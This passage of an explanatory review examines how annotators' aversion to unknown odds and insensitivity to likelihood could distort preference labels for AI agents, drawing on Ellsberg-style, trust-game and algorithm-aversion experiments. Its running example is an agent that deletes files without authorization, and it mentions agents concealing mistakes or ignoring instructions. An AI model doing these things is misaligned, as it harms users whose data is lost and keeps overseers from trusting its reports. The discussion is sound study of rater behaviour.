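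AI actions usually carry both a possible gain and a possible loss, and Kocher and colleagues tested three bets of that kind. The closest to a rare failure offered a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10. In the direct choice, 58% took the unknown bag, which could be due to chance, but the nine comparisons showed a slight aversion to it. With the odds reversed, so that people would probably lose, 67% took the unknown bag, and the comparisons also showed a preference for it. The prediction that annotators will be too lenient toward a system that usually fails therefore has better support than the prediction that they will be too harsh on one that rarely fails. Neither bet resembles a failure whose harm is many times larger than the benefit of success, and the rarest unknown event had a 10% chance.

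The Dutch results suggest that a-insensitivity could matter more than aversion. On a scale from 0 (responding fully to changes in likelihood) to 1 (not responding at all), the median was 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the a-insensitive annotator in the disk-space example, who valued deletion at 0.30 hours. With the median Dutch attitudes, an annotator who believed deletion was 95% safe would treat it as about 65% safe and value it at a loss of 0.74 hours. This is an extrapolation, because the stock market events in the study had historically happened between 24% and 76% of the time, but it shows that an ordinary degree of a-insensitivity could count heavily against an agent that almost never fails.

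### Comparison and felt competence

Ambiguity aversion tends to be stronger when people see the unknown bet next to a known one than when they judge it alone, according to earlier work that Binmore and colleagues review. In 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky called this comparative ignorance, proposing that people notice how little they know when they compare the bet with something they understand better.

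Preference labels come from this kind of contrast. An annotator who compares asking with deleting sees a nearly certain action next to an uncertain one, which should bring out any aversion to unknown odds. An annotator who scores the deletion alone has less reason to think about its unknown failure rate. The two methods could rank the same actions differently, even with the same annotators and beliefs. If both transcripts show a deletion, neither action is a safe benchmark, but the annotator may still prefer the agent whose work is easier to follow.

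Ambiguity aversion also depends on how competent people feel. In 1991, Chip Heath and Amos Tversky asked people to predict natural events, then let them bet on either their prediction or a chance device with the same perceived probability. According to *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024), people chose based on how knowledgeable and confident they felt about the event. Someone who knows football might bet on a match result they judge 70% likely rather than on a lottery with a known 70% chance of winning, but choose the lottery over a result they judge equally likely in an election they haven't followed.

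A system administrator might accept a deletion that another annotator rejects, even if both put the failure rate at 5%. This could affect single scores as well as comparisons, because a person can feel unqualified without seeing an alternative. It could also mislead a developer who hires experts for difficult tasks, because the experts' more favorable labels might reflect better knowledge of which files are disposable, or just greater comfort with judging files. An expert's confidence may be misplaced, since someone can know a lot about files without knowing how often a particular agent misreads them.

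### How much is unknown

Ellsberg's urn gives no information about its contents, but in most real situations people have some information. An annotator, for example, may have seen an agent work ten times or a hundred. One way to measure ambiguity is by the spread of failure rates the annotator still considers possible.

Suppose an annotator starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The average is 50%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. After 10 runs without a failure, Bayes' rule brings the average down to 8% and the standard deviation to 8 points. After 100 such runs, the average is about 1% and the standard deviation about 1 point.

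Aversion generally grows with the degree of ambiguity, and some people like a slightly ambiguous bet but avoid a very ambiguous one. Experimental estimates of how much a sample of past results changes people's preferences range from a strong effect to none. *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022), an earlier analysis of the Dutch data, suggests that information may reduce a-insensitivity but leave aversion largely unchanged.

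In a side-by-side comparison, a new agent could lose to a familiar one that the annotator believes is no more reliable. When the new agent is rated on its own, its scores could rise as annotators see more of its work. A developer couldn't tell from the scores alone why they rose, since a clean record makes people both more optimistic about the agent and less unsure. Annotators who see only a few runs face far more ambiguity than a developer with thousands of test results, so the two could disagree about an action even if their best guesses about the chance of failure matched.

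### When someone else knows the odds

In many laboratory experiments somebody filled the urn, so participants may suspect that the experimenter knows what is in it. Chen argues that they are applying an everyday habit of avoiding deals with better-informed people, and designed an experiment in which no one knew more than anyone else.

In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 people each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. For each participant, the winning symbol was the one that most of the others had picked, so nobody knew in advance which symbol would win. Participants could bet on a symbol or on a fair coin, and in 14 of the sessions they preferred the symbols. A second version replaced the majority rule with a draw from an urn filled with the others' symbols, and people again tended to prefer the unknown odds.

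One problem is that a bet on a symbol can have better odds than a coin flip. In one session of the second version, 60% of the participants picked the same arrow, so anyone who bet on that arrow had about a 60% chance of winning. In the first version, people tended to bet on the symbol they had picked for others, perhaps because they expected others to share their taste. Chen accepts that such optimism may have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity.

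Other attempts to remove the informed party have had mixed results. In one that Chen describes, fellow participants filled the urn and the aversion disappeared. In another, Oechssler and Roomets filled the urn by dropping balls through a box of irregularly placed nails, so that nobody controlled its contents. Most people still avoided the urn, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that participants had heard that the nails were meant to make the contents unpredictable, which may have led them to avoid it.

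Annotators usually know less than the developer, who may have measured the failure rate and not told them. If suspicion drives their caution, they should be more cautious about a failure rate that the developer knows and withholds than about one that nobody knows. That could lower the score of every agent action rated on its own. In comparisons, it would mostly hurt actions like deletion, since asking first gives the user a chance to catch a problem the developer hasn't disclosed. But the analogy with betting is loose, because an experimenter saves money when a participant loses, while a developer who wants a useful reward model gains nothing from an annotator's mistake.

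### Mistake, belief or preference

If ambiguity aversion comes from difficulty calculating probabilities, training annotators in probability might remove it. The main evidence for this explanation is that people who dislike unknown odds often also dislike known odds that take several steps to work out. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti tested whether this connection holds for people who are good at such calculations. They recruited 125 social science students and 84 participants at an international congress of actuaries, who price risk for a living.

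Each person valued several bets on the color of a card. The simplest used a deck that was half red and half black. In a two-step bet, a deck was chosen at random from two, one with 25% red cards and one with 75%, and then a card was drawn, so the overall chance of each color was still 50%. In a third bet, the mix of colors was unknown. Students could win €20 and actuaries €200, though only one in ten actuaries was paid.

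Students valued the two-step bet about 14% less than the simple one, while actuaries valued it only 2% less, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet both groups valued the unknown deck 19% less. The actuaries could evidently do the arithmetic and still disliked unknown odds. Dislike of complexity helped explain ambiguity aversion only among the students.

Annotators with strong mathematical training might therefore be just as ambiguity averse as others, though they might be less put off by complicated evidence, such as a transcript in which several things have to go right in sequence. In the Dutch study, the most numerate group did come closest to treating unknown odds like known ones. But that study classified people partly by a-insensitivity, which Aydogan and colleagues didn't measure because all their bets had odds of about fifty-fifty.

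The preprint *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk* concludes that avoidance of ambiguous options often reflects imprecise learning rather than an inherent dislike of uncertainty. In two experiments, with 53 and 298 participants, people sampled outcomes linked to different colors and then made choices for real rewards. Those whose choices implied more widely spread beliefs about the outcomes were more likely to avoid ambiguous options. The spread of beliefs also explained apparent age differences in avoidance better than preferences did.

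The result doesn't require a conclusion that strong, because in the smooth model a wider spread lowers the value of a bet only for someone who is ambiguity averse. But the experiments do give good reason to doubt that people differ only in attitude. Two annotators with the same aversion could give opposite labels because one has seen fifty runs by the agent and the other has seen three.

Some choices don't fit any of the standard theories. Kuzmics and colleagues offered 27 people a $10 prize for a correct bet. Participants could bet on white, which had a known 49% chance, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. The bet would follow two sample draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn, and participants had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible pair.

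Seventeen of the 27 chose white both after green-then-yellow and after yellow-then-green. They could have bet on green in the first case and yellow in the second. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so this plan picks each color half the time and wins exactly 50% of the time when the draws are mixed, while white wins 49%. The order of the draws randomizes the bet, as Raiffa's coin does. One more person chose a different plan with the same kind of flaw, so 18 people made choices that are inconsistent with every standard model of ambiguity aversion.

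Of the 17, 15 also said they would choose white without sample draws, as people do in Ellsberg's version. Although confusion is an obvious explanation, since the better plan is hard to spot, Kuzmics and colleagues argue that the same motive probably lies behind both choices, in which case the standard theories misdescribe the original behavior too. The sample is small, and the true share of such people could be from 46% to 83%. Even so, a developer who used maxmin or the smooth model to correct labels for ambiguity aversion could be relying on a theory that many annotators don't follow.

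### How stable attitudes are

People's attitudes to ambiguity differ far more than the averages suggest. *Off the charts*, a global study by l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), found massive differences that it could not explain. Attitudes to known risks don't reliably predict attitudes to ambiguity either. Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two, although the ambiguity-averse group in the Netherlands was also the most risk averse.

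The Dutch researchers sorted people into four types, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One type treated unknown odds much like known ones. Two were strongly a-insensitive, one of them ambiguity averse and the other slightly ambiguity seeking. The last type chose so erratically that the researchers could learn little about their attitudes from their answers. Errors were also common among the other types. In a typical wave, 55% of people contradicted themselves at least once by valuing an event more highly than a broader event that included it.

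Von Gaudecker and colleagues measured the same people up to six times between November 2018 and May 2021. The correlation between an early and a late measurement was only 0.25 for ambiguity aversion and 0.36 for a-insensitivity. Most of the apparent change was measurement error. After correcting for it, people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones almost perfectly, with coefficients between 0.95 and 0.99. Average attitudes shifted slightly in May 2020, shortly after the pandemic had disrupted the stock market.

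A single test would therefore be an unreliable measure of an individual annotator's attitude to ambiguity. If underlying attitudes don't change, a correlation of 0.25 means that only about a quarter of the variation in one round of scores reflects lasting differences between people. Averaging six rounds would raise that share to about two thirds.

In one wave, participants also bet on whether the coming Dutch winter would be unusually warm or cold. After correction for error, ambiguity aversion carried over fully from the stock market to the weather, with a coefficient of 1.04, statistically indistinguishable from 1. A-insensitivity carried over only partly, at 0.60. Von Gaudecker and colleagues think aversion is a general trait, while people may perceive different amounts of ambiguity in different topics. If that extends to AI, a developer might learn something about annotators' aversion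 from bets on the stock market, but would have to measure a-insensitivity with questions about AI.

### Bets for oneself and judgments of conduct

Annotation differs from these experiments more than betting on the stock market differs from betting on the weather. Almost everyone in the experiments bet for their own money, and the results affected nobody else. Annotators usually earn the same whether a deletion turns out well or badly, and any lost file belongs to someone else. They might care less about unknown odds because they have nothing at stake, or more because they feel responsible for a stranger's files. Chen mentions one study that found no ambiguity aversion in decisions about a charitable project in rural India or a treatment for severe disease, so the results from bets may not apply to choices with other kinds of consequences.

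An annotator who rejects an unauthorized deletion may be objecting to the AI's conduct. People who avoid a bag of chips may be pessimistic, confused or averse to ambiguity, but they can't have that objection, because a bag can't be careless or break a rule. The participants in Kocher's experiment could also look inside the bag when they had finished, whereas an annotator may never find out whether anyone needed the deleted files.

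## Measuring beliefs separately from attitudes to ambiguity

To find out whether an annotator distrusts an agent or just dislikes unknown odds, a researcher has to know what the annotator believes. This is fairly easy in urn experiments, where participants have no reason to think red is likelier than black. The researcher can assume they consider each color 50% likely and attribute any departure from that to their attitude to ambiguity. The researcher can't assume that annotators consider an agent equally likely to succeed or fail. An annotator who values a bet on the agent finishing cleanly the same as a bet with a known 45% chance of winning may believe a clean finish is 45% likely, or may believe it is 60% likely but value the bet less because the 60% is a guess.

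*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduces indexes of ambiguity aversion and a-insensitivity that a researcher can calculate without knowing the person's beliefs. *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2018) applies the method to trust between people and gives a formula that also recovers the beliefs.

### Matching an event with known odds

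The method uses matching probabilities. An event's matching probability is the known chance of winning a prize that makes a person indifferent between taking that chance and winning the same prize if the event occurs. To estimate it, Li and colleagues first let people choose between €15 if the event happened and a 50% chance of €15. In the next question, the known chance rose if they had bet on the event and fell if they had chosen the known chance. Four questions gave an estimate.

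An annotator whose true matching probability for a clean finish is 45% would choose a known 50% chance over a bet on the agent, then choose the bet over known chances of 26%, 38% and 44%. The procedure would record 47%, because four questions can distinguish only 16 values, from 5% to 95% in steps of 6 points.

As with Ellsberg's urns, attitude to risk doesn't affect the answer, because both options pay the same prize or nothing. Suppose a person gives event E a weight of W(E) and a known chance m a weight of w(m). If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the two bets are equally good when

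W(E) × u(€15) = w(m) × u(€15)

The utility of €15 cancels, which leaves W(E) = w(m). Li and colleagues point out that this makes ambiguity attitudes easier to measure than risk attitudes.

Similarly, disliking the agent's conduct usually gives an annotator no reason to prefer either bet. Someone who objects to unauthorized deletions cannot prevent one by choosing the bet with the known chance.

### Two indexes from six answers

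The researcher first divides the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which will happen. For example, an agent might finish a task cleanly, finish only part of it, or do harm. The annotator gives a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events, such as "cleanly or partly." Let m_s be the average matching probability for the three single events and m_c the average for the three pairs.

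An annotator who is neutral toward ambiguity has matching probabilities equal to their beliefs. The researcher doesn't know those beliefs, but the probabilities of the three single events must add up to 1. Each event belongs to two of the pairs, so the pair probabilities add up to 2. A neutral annotator's matching probabilities therefore average m_s = 1/3 for single events and m_c = 2/3 for pairs, however reliable they think the agent is. The indexes measure departures from these two averages.

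Ambiguity aversion: b = 1 − m_s − m_c

A-insensitivity: a = 3 × [1/3 − (m_c − m_s)]

Someone who dislikes unknown odds will swap a bet on any of the events for a lower known chance of winning than a neutral person would, which lowers both averages and raises b. The index is 0 for a neutral person, 1 for someone who would swap any bet with unknown odds for even the smallest known chance, and negative for someone who prefers unknown odds.

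The second index, a, compares the two averages. Adding a second event to a bet should raise the chance of winning by 1/3 on average. If it raises a person's matching probability by less, the person responds too little to likelihood, and a is above 0. If pairs and single events get the same average, a is 1. The a-insensitive annotator in the disk-space example, who turned a belief of p into a weight of 0.8p + 0.1, would score a = 0.2 and b = 0.

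Neither index is specific to a single theory. A maxmin chooser who considers a range of probabilities can score above zero on both, because a wide range lowers the value of every bet and blurs the difference between likely and unlikely events. In an example from Li and colleagues, such a person has a matching probability of 1/6 for every single event and 1/3 for every pair, so both indexes equal 0.5.

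### Recovering the beliefs

For event i and the pair jk made up of the other two events, the person's belief in i is

p_i = [3(m_c − m_s) + 3m_i − 3m_jk + 2(1 − a)] / [6(1 − a)]

Since 3(m_c − m_s) equals 1 − a, this simplifies to

p_i = 1/2 + (m_i − m_jk) / [2(1 − a)]

The shorter version compares the event with its opposite. Suppose a person's matching probabilities rise in a straight line with belief, so that m = k + (1 − a)p for some constant k. Ambiguity aversion lowers k, which lowers both matching probabilities equally, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect. A-insensitivity flattens the line, which narrows the gap between the two matching probabilities. Dividing that gap by 1 − a recovers the difference between the person's beliefs in the event and its opposite.

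The result is the belief of what Li and colleagues call an "ambiguity neutral twin," someone who is neutral to ambiguity but otherwise identical to the person. For people who have no single probability in mind, the number summarizes their choices, and they might not recognize it as their opinion.

### An agent with three possible outcomes

Suppose an annotator gives these six matching probabilities for an agent. The numbers are invented.

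| What the agent does | Matching probability | Recovered belief |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes cleanly | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Finishes partly | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Does harm | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Finishes cleanly or partly | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Finishes cleanly or does harm | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Finishes partly or does harm | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The single events average 0.267 and the pairs average 0.483. The aversion index is therefore b = 1 − 0.267 − 0.483 = 0.25, and the insensitivity index is a = 3 × (0.333 − 0.217) = 0.35. The annotator dislikes unknown odds and also responds too little to changes in likelihood.

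The opposite of a clean finish is "partly or harm," which has a matching probability of 0.30. The annotator's belief in a clean finish is therefore 0.5 + (0.45 − 0.30)/(2 × 0.65), or about 0.62. A developer who took the raw matching probability of 0.45 as the annotator's belief would wrongly conclude that the annotator expects the agent to fall short more often than not.

The three single answers add up to 0.80, and scaling them up to total 1 would not recover the beliefs. It would put the belief in a clean finish at 0.56, which is still too low, and the belief in harm at about 0.13, well above the correct 0.08. Scaling works only if every answer falls short of the belief by the same proportion, but a-insensitivity inflates small probabilities while aversion reduces all of them. For harm, the two effects nearly cancel, and the raw answer of 0.10 is slightly higher than the belief.

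The third event makes the belief identifiable because it lets the researcher measure how much the person's answers change with likelihood. Asking only about a clean finish and its opposite would be simpler and would still give the aversion index, since 1 − 0.45 − 0.30 is again 0.25. But those two answers would imply a belief of 0.58 with no a-insensitivity and 0.75 with an a-insensitivity index of 0.7.

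### Belief hedges

Three events and their pairs are an example of what Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, call a belief hedge, a set of events for which a person's unknown beliefs cancel out. The simplest hedge is an event and its opposite, because their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the person thinks. A researcher could also divide an agent's behavior into four events. A neutral person's matching probabilities would then average one quarter for single events and three quarters for groups of three. *Belief hedges* uses such sets to define improved indexes that are valid under all popular theories of ambiguity. According to Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, these indexes require only that people can rank any two bets, rank them consistently and prefer better bets to worse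 ones. The formula for beliefs also needs further assumptions, such as the straight-line relationship between belief and matching probability.

### What the insensitivity index picks up

A high insensitivity index could mean that a person handles probabilities poorly or that they have little idea what the probabilities are. Henkel tested the second explanation with bets on future weather. Participants estimated the chance of an event and then said how precise they thought the estimate was, which produced an interval of probabilities. Henkel compared the average width of these intervals with the insensitivity index from the same people's bets.

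The two measures correlated at 0.40 to 0.54, or 0.51 to 0.63 after correction for measurement error. When Henkel asked about weather further in the future, people gave wider intervals and their bets became less sensitive to likelihood. A-insensitivity rose most among people whose intervals widened most, and did not rise among those whose intervals hardly changed. Ambiguity aversion was unrelated to interval width.

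For the annotator in the example, an index of 0.35 could mean that they think the chance of a clean finish could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Under alpha-maxmin, they would then have to put about 86% of the weight on the bottom of that range to arrive at 0.45. Evidence about the agent should narrow the range and lower the index, but it might not change the weight on the worst case. This is consistent with the Dutch data, where there is a hint that information reduces a-insensitivity more than aversion.

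A-insensitivity also has causes other than lack of knowledge. Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure increased it but left ambiguity aversion unchanged. If annotators react the same way, rushed annotators' labels would depend less on how reliable an agent is, even if they know as much about the agent as everyone else.

*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) proposes measuring the range more directly, using bets designed to reveal the interval of probabilities that a person considers possible for a natural event. Henkel's questions are quicker, but people had no financial reason to answer them carefully, so the correlation with real bets is important evidence that the stated intervals reflect what people believe.

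### A game of trust

Li and colleagues used the method to study why people trust a stranger. They recruited 182 people through a university laboratory in Rotterdam and paired each with an anonymous partner. A person who refused to trust the partner got €10 for certain, and so did the partner. If the person trusted, the partner chose how to divide a larger sum:

| Partner's choice | Person who trusted | Partner |
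|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | €15 | €15 |
| Middle option | €10 | €18 |
| Selfish option | €8 | €22 |

The researchers used the partner's three options as the three events they needed. After deciding whether to trust, each participant made 24 choices between a bet on the partner's behavior and a known chance of winning €15. Everyone had already drawn a sealed envelope containing the one decision that would count for payment, so they could not improve later offers by answering strategically.

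Li and colleagues dropped 20 people who had at least twice valued a single event more highly than a pair of events that included it. Of the remaining 162, 54% chose to trust. Among the partners, 22% reciprocated, 25% took the middle option and 53% were selfish. At those rates, trusting earned about €10.04 on average, almost exactly the same as refusing. A person who knew the rates and cared only about average earnings would have had little reason to prefer either choice.

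The median aversion index was zero, so the typical participant neither avoided nor sought ambiguity. Individuals varied widely, with indexes from −0.78 to 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The design may have hidden some aversion, because people bet on both an event and its opposite without knowing which choice their envelope held, so the bets could hedge each other. Bets on red and blue chips did this for some participants in an experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li.

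Ambiguity aversion still helped to predict who would trust after controlling for beliefs, a-insensitivity and demographic factors. An increase of one standard deviation in aversion lowered the predicted probability of trusting by 8 percentage points. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether trust was related to attitudes to known risks, and had found no clear link.

Beliefs mattered more. Li and colleagues measured optimism by subtracting a person's belief that the partner would be selfish from their belief that the partner would reciprocate. For someone with an insensitivity index of 0, one standard deviation more optimism raised the predicted probability of trusting by 26 percentage points. The increase was 22 points at the median index of 0.16 and 15 points at the 75th percentile, 0.34. More a-insensitive people therefore acted less on their beliefs. At the same level of optimism, a higher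 index went with less trust among optimists and more trust among pessimists.

The fitted model implies that beliefs have no effect on trust at an index of about 0.62. Few participants scored that high, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the median in the Dutch panel was 0.6. If annotators resemble the Dutch panel more than these laboratory participants, their labels could reveal much less about their beliefs than the trust game suggests. All these results are also correlational, since Li and colleagues measured people's attitudes but did not change them.

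### The same refusal for different reasons

Researchers have often used trust games to study social preferences, such as dislike of unequal pay. Li and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion is easy to mistake for one of these preferences. A person who thinks the partner's three options are equally likely expects trusting to pay €11 on average, and will trust if they care only about that average.

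Now suppose the person dislikes earning less than the partner, and each euro of difference lowers their satisfaction as much as losing 15 cents would. The value of trusting drops to €9.90, and the person refuses. Someone else may not mind inequality but dislike ambiguity, and so put half of the weight on the worst outcome before averaging the rest. That person values trusting at €9.50 and also refuses. A researcher who sees only the refusals might conclude that both people care about inequality.

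A-insensitivity can produce the opposite error. If the first person also gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcome, the value of trusting rises to €10.18, so the person trusts and seems not to mind inequality. A label that favors deletion could hide an objection to unauthorized deletion in the same way. In the disk-space example, however, a-insensitivity works against the agent because the worst outcome is much further from the average than the best one.

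### Asking people whether they trust

Researchers can ask people directly in a survey what they believe, which is less laborious than eliciting six matching probabilities. Li and colleagues included three standard survey questions, such as whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful in dealing with people." People with more optimistic beliefs about their partner gave more trusting answers. The researchers found no significant link between the answers and either index of ambiguity attitude, and they conclude that such questions measure belief.

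This suggests that a direct question could help separate distrust from ambiguity aversion, but the evidence is thin. Beliefs and ambiguity attitudes together explained only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The estimated link between ambiguity aversion and reported trust was negative, and it was too imprecise to rule out that people who dislike unknown odds describe themselves as somewhat less trusting. The questions were also about people in general, while the bets were about one partner, so a question about a particular agent might match beliefs about that agent more closely.

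Recovered beliefs can still be wrong. Participants tended to expect others to behave as they did. Those who reciprocated when they played the partner's role thought their own partners were most likely to reciprocate, and selfish players expected their partners to be selfish. Since most partners were selfish, the selfish players' beliefs were the most accurate. An annotator who is careful with other people's files might similarly expect too much care from an agent, and correcting for ambiguity attitude would not remove that error.

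### People and machines as sources of uncertainty

In the trust game, both players were people. Two later studies compare trust in people with trust in machines and measure both beliefs and ambiguity attitudes.

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* reports a laboratory experiment, with real payments, on financial forecasts from human analysts and from machine learning. Participants had similar attitudes to ambiguity for both sources. They were ambiguity seeking, meaning they liked betting on whether a forecast would be accurate, and they responded too little to differences in how likely it was to be accurate. But they believed the machine's forecasts were more accurate, and this optimism predicted greater trust in the machine.

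If annotators treat AI agents in the same way, a difference in how they rate people and machines would come from their expectations, not from a special discomfort with a machine's unknown odds. The comparison covers only forecasts, though. A bad forecast can lose money, but it can't delete anyone's files, and the participants might no longer favor ambiguity if an agent could do that kind of harm.

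As in the trust game, more a-insensitive participants were less likely to act on their beliefs. People who knew more about finance were also more a-insensitive, possibly because they understood how uncertain forecasts are. But in the Dutch panel, the most numerate people came closest to treating unknown odds like known ones, so skill with numbers and knowledge of a subject may well have different effects. A developer who hires experts to judge agents could therefore get more accurate beliefs that have less influence on the labels.

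Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that chose each option as often as humans did, so the odds were the same. People trusted the human less, even though their beliefs about their partner's behavior and their ambiguity attitudes were the same in both versions. The difference in trust remained after the researchers controlled for beliefs and attitudes. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger toward human partners while people were deciding.

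Delle Foglie and colleagues attribute the difference to betrayal aversion, which means that people find it worse to lose €2 because another person chose to take advantage of them than to lose it through bad luck. Risk attitude is an unlikely explanation because the gamble was the same with both partners. In the terms used here, betrayal aversion is a form of dislike, since it would persist if people knew the exact chance of betrayal.

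Betrayal aversion led people to trust the machine more than humans, but the machine only reproduced human choices at random, so people had little reason to take a selfish choice personally. Annotators might react differently to an agent that conceals a mistake or ignores an instruction. If they see that as a betrayal, they could rate the agent lower even when they think it is unlikely to happen again and are not averse to ambiguity. Neither the indexes nor the recovered beliefs would explain the low rating, just as they didn't explain the lower trust in humans.

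### Prizes of different sizes

Comparing indexes between annotators is safest under theories in which ambiguity changes the weight given to events, such as maxmin, alpha-maxmin and source theory. In the smooth model, ambiguity attitude instead affects how outcomes are valued, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the indexes then depend on the size of the prize.

The smooth-model annotator from the disk-space example, who thought failure rates of 0 and 10% were equally likely, shows how much this can matter. If the prize is worth as much to the annotator as one saved hour, bets on the deletion's success and failure give an aversion index of about 0.02. If it is worth five hours, the same annotator's index is about 0.07. Using the same prize for everyone would help, but €15 is worth more to some people than to others.

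### Prizes instead of harms

Participants in these experiments could win a prize or nothing. A rating of an AI action often depends on a possible loss, and people's attitudes to ambiguity can reverse between gains and losses, as the fourfold pattern shows. An annotator could be neutral to ambiguity when betting on an agent for €15 but averse to it when the agent might destroy a week's work. The recovered belief should apply to both situations, but the aversion index might not.

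Another difficulty is that some annotators might feel uncomfortable profiting from a bet that pays out if the agent does harm. Suppose the annotator in the example lowers every matching probability that involves harm by 0.05. The answers for "harm," "cleanly or harm" and "partly or harm" become 0.05, 0.45 and 0.25. The aversion index rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and the insensitivity index from 0.35 to 0.40. The recovered belief in harm falls from 8% to zero, so an annotator who is uncomfortable with the bet would appear certain that the agent will do no harm.

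Ordinary imprecision can also shift the measured belief, though by less. Suppose a researcher measures the original annotator's beliefs with the trust game's four-question procedure. The annotator is indifferent between a known 50% chance and a bet on "cleanly or harm," so the first choice on that pair could go either way. The formula gives a belief in harm of about 9% if the annotator picks the bet and 5% if the annotator picks the known chance.

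Beliefs about rare events are even harder to separate from attitudes to ambiguity. *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) reports an experiment similar to Ellsberg's but with very unlikely events. People gave these events too much weight, and more when they considered one alone than when it was part of a larger event. Unlike in the example, matching probabilities then don't rise in a single straight line with belief. The trust game's procedure also could not record values below 5%, so it could not distinguish an annotator who expects harm once in a hundred runs from one who expects it once in ten thousand.

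### The cost of asking

Measuring six matching probabilities took 24 choices, and participants first had to answer four comprehension questions correctly. Li and colleagues still excluded about one in nine participants for contradicting themselves too often. One of the remaining participants gave every event the same matching probability, which makes a equal to 1 and the formula for beliefs divide by zero. That person's beliefs could not be identified, because someone who treats all events alike makes the same choices whatever they believe.

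Annotators who compare hundreds of transcripts could not answer 24 extra questions about each one. A researcher could measure their attitudes to ambiguity once and reuse the results, but a-insensitivity changes with the topic and with what people know, so an index measured for one kind of agent might not apply to another. The repeated tests in the Netherlands also showed that a single round of questions gives a noisy measure of an individual's attitudes.

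Real bets also require a known outcome before anyone can be paid. In the trust game, the partner's decision settled every bet within the session. If an annotator bet that an agent would finish cleanly, someone would have to find out whether it did. For the deletion, that would mean asking every team that might have needed the files.

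## Experiments on relying on opaque algorithms

Few experiments on people's use of algorithms have measured ambiguity attitudes. The two that measured them toward both people and machines found similar attitudes. Most other experiments record only whether a person followed or avoided an algorithm. Someone who avoids an algorithm may think it is inaccurate, dislike relying on algorithms, or dislike not knowing how accurate it is. An experiment's design can sometimes rule out one of these causes.

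### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For decades, the belief that people distrust algorithms rested mainly on anecdotes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces this belief to the 1950s, when experts were reluctant to accept that a simple statistical formula could outperform their judgment.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) gave algorithm aversion its name. Participants saw forecasts from an algorithm, a human, both or neither, then chose whether the algorithm's or the human's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In one type of task, the human forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the algorithm's.

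Aversion to unknown odds explains this result poorly, because the participants who had never seen the algorithm perform knew least about its accuracy but were more willing to rely on it. The fall in confidence suggests that participants' beliefs changed, although they seem to have compared the algorithm with a perfect forecaster instead of the human one.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. People were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, even though they had little idea how the algorithm worked. If opacity alone deterred people, they should have been less likely to follow the algorithm's advice.

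People can also prefer humans to AI because they think highly of the humans. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research in which people preferred human experts to AI, especially in health care. They responded to the AI's advice about equally in health care and finance, but gave the human expert more weight in health care than in finance.

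*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) uses the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment even though algorithms generally perform better. It also describes a softer form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about which is better. Unknown odds could matter most in the softer form because people lack that evidence.

Other researchers count every rejection of correct advice as aversion. By that measure, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports similar rates on an airplane identification task for the general public (45.1%) and people at the US Military Academy at West Point (44.4%). The measure does not separate people who thought the algorithm was often wrong from those who trusted its accuracy but disliked taking its advice.

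### Judging answers labeled as human or AI

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tried to separate beliefs about accuracy from distaste. In the underlying model, an evaluator reads an answer and combines what it reveals about quality with a prior belief about whoever wrote it. The evaluator approves the answer if its expected quality is higher than a personal cost of approving work from that source. The average difference in how evaluators value human and AI answers is

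Aversion = [τ_q / (τ_q + τ_s)] × (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

Here μ_H and μ_A are the believed average abilities of humans and algorithms, and c_H and c_A are the respective costs of approving their work. τ_q is the precision of the prior belief, and τ_s is the precision of the evidence in the answer. Better evidence raises τ_s, which reduces the effect of beliefs about ability but leaves distaste unchanged.

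Suppose evaluators' prior belief is that humans are better than AI by 0.4 units of quality, and their distaste for AI adds 0.1 to their aversion. If the prior belief and the evidence are equally precise, aversion is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the evidence is nine times as precise as the prior, aversion falls to 0.14, of which 0.1 is distaste.

The model has no term for ambiguity. It assumes that evaluators care only about expected quality and that ability varies as much among algorithms as among humans. An evaluator who disliked not knowing the AI's ability would also become less averse as the evidence improved, so the test would count that dislike as an effect of beliefs.

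Antoniou preregistered the experiment and ran it online in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. Each participant judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgment. Some participants got "objective" questions, such as how a tax would affect the price of apples. Others got "subjective" ones, such as whether a rent freeze would relieve a housing crisis. Antoniou attributed the answers to academic economists, attributed them to AI chatbots, or did not name a source. The answers were the same in each case, and three of the five were correct.

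The outcome was net votes, the number of answers a participant marked correct minus the number marked incorrect.

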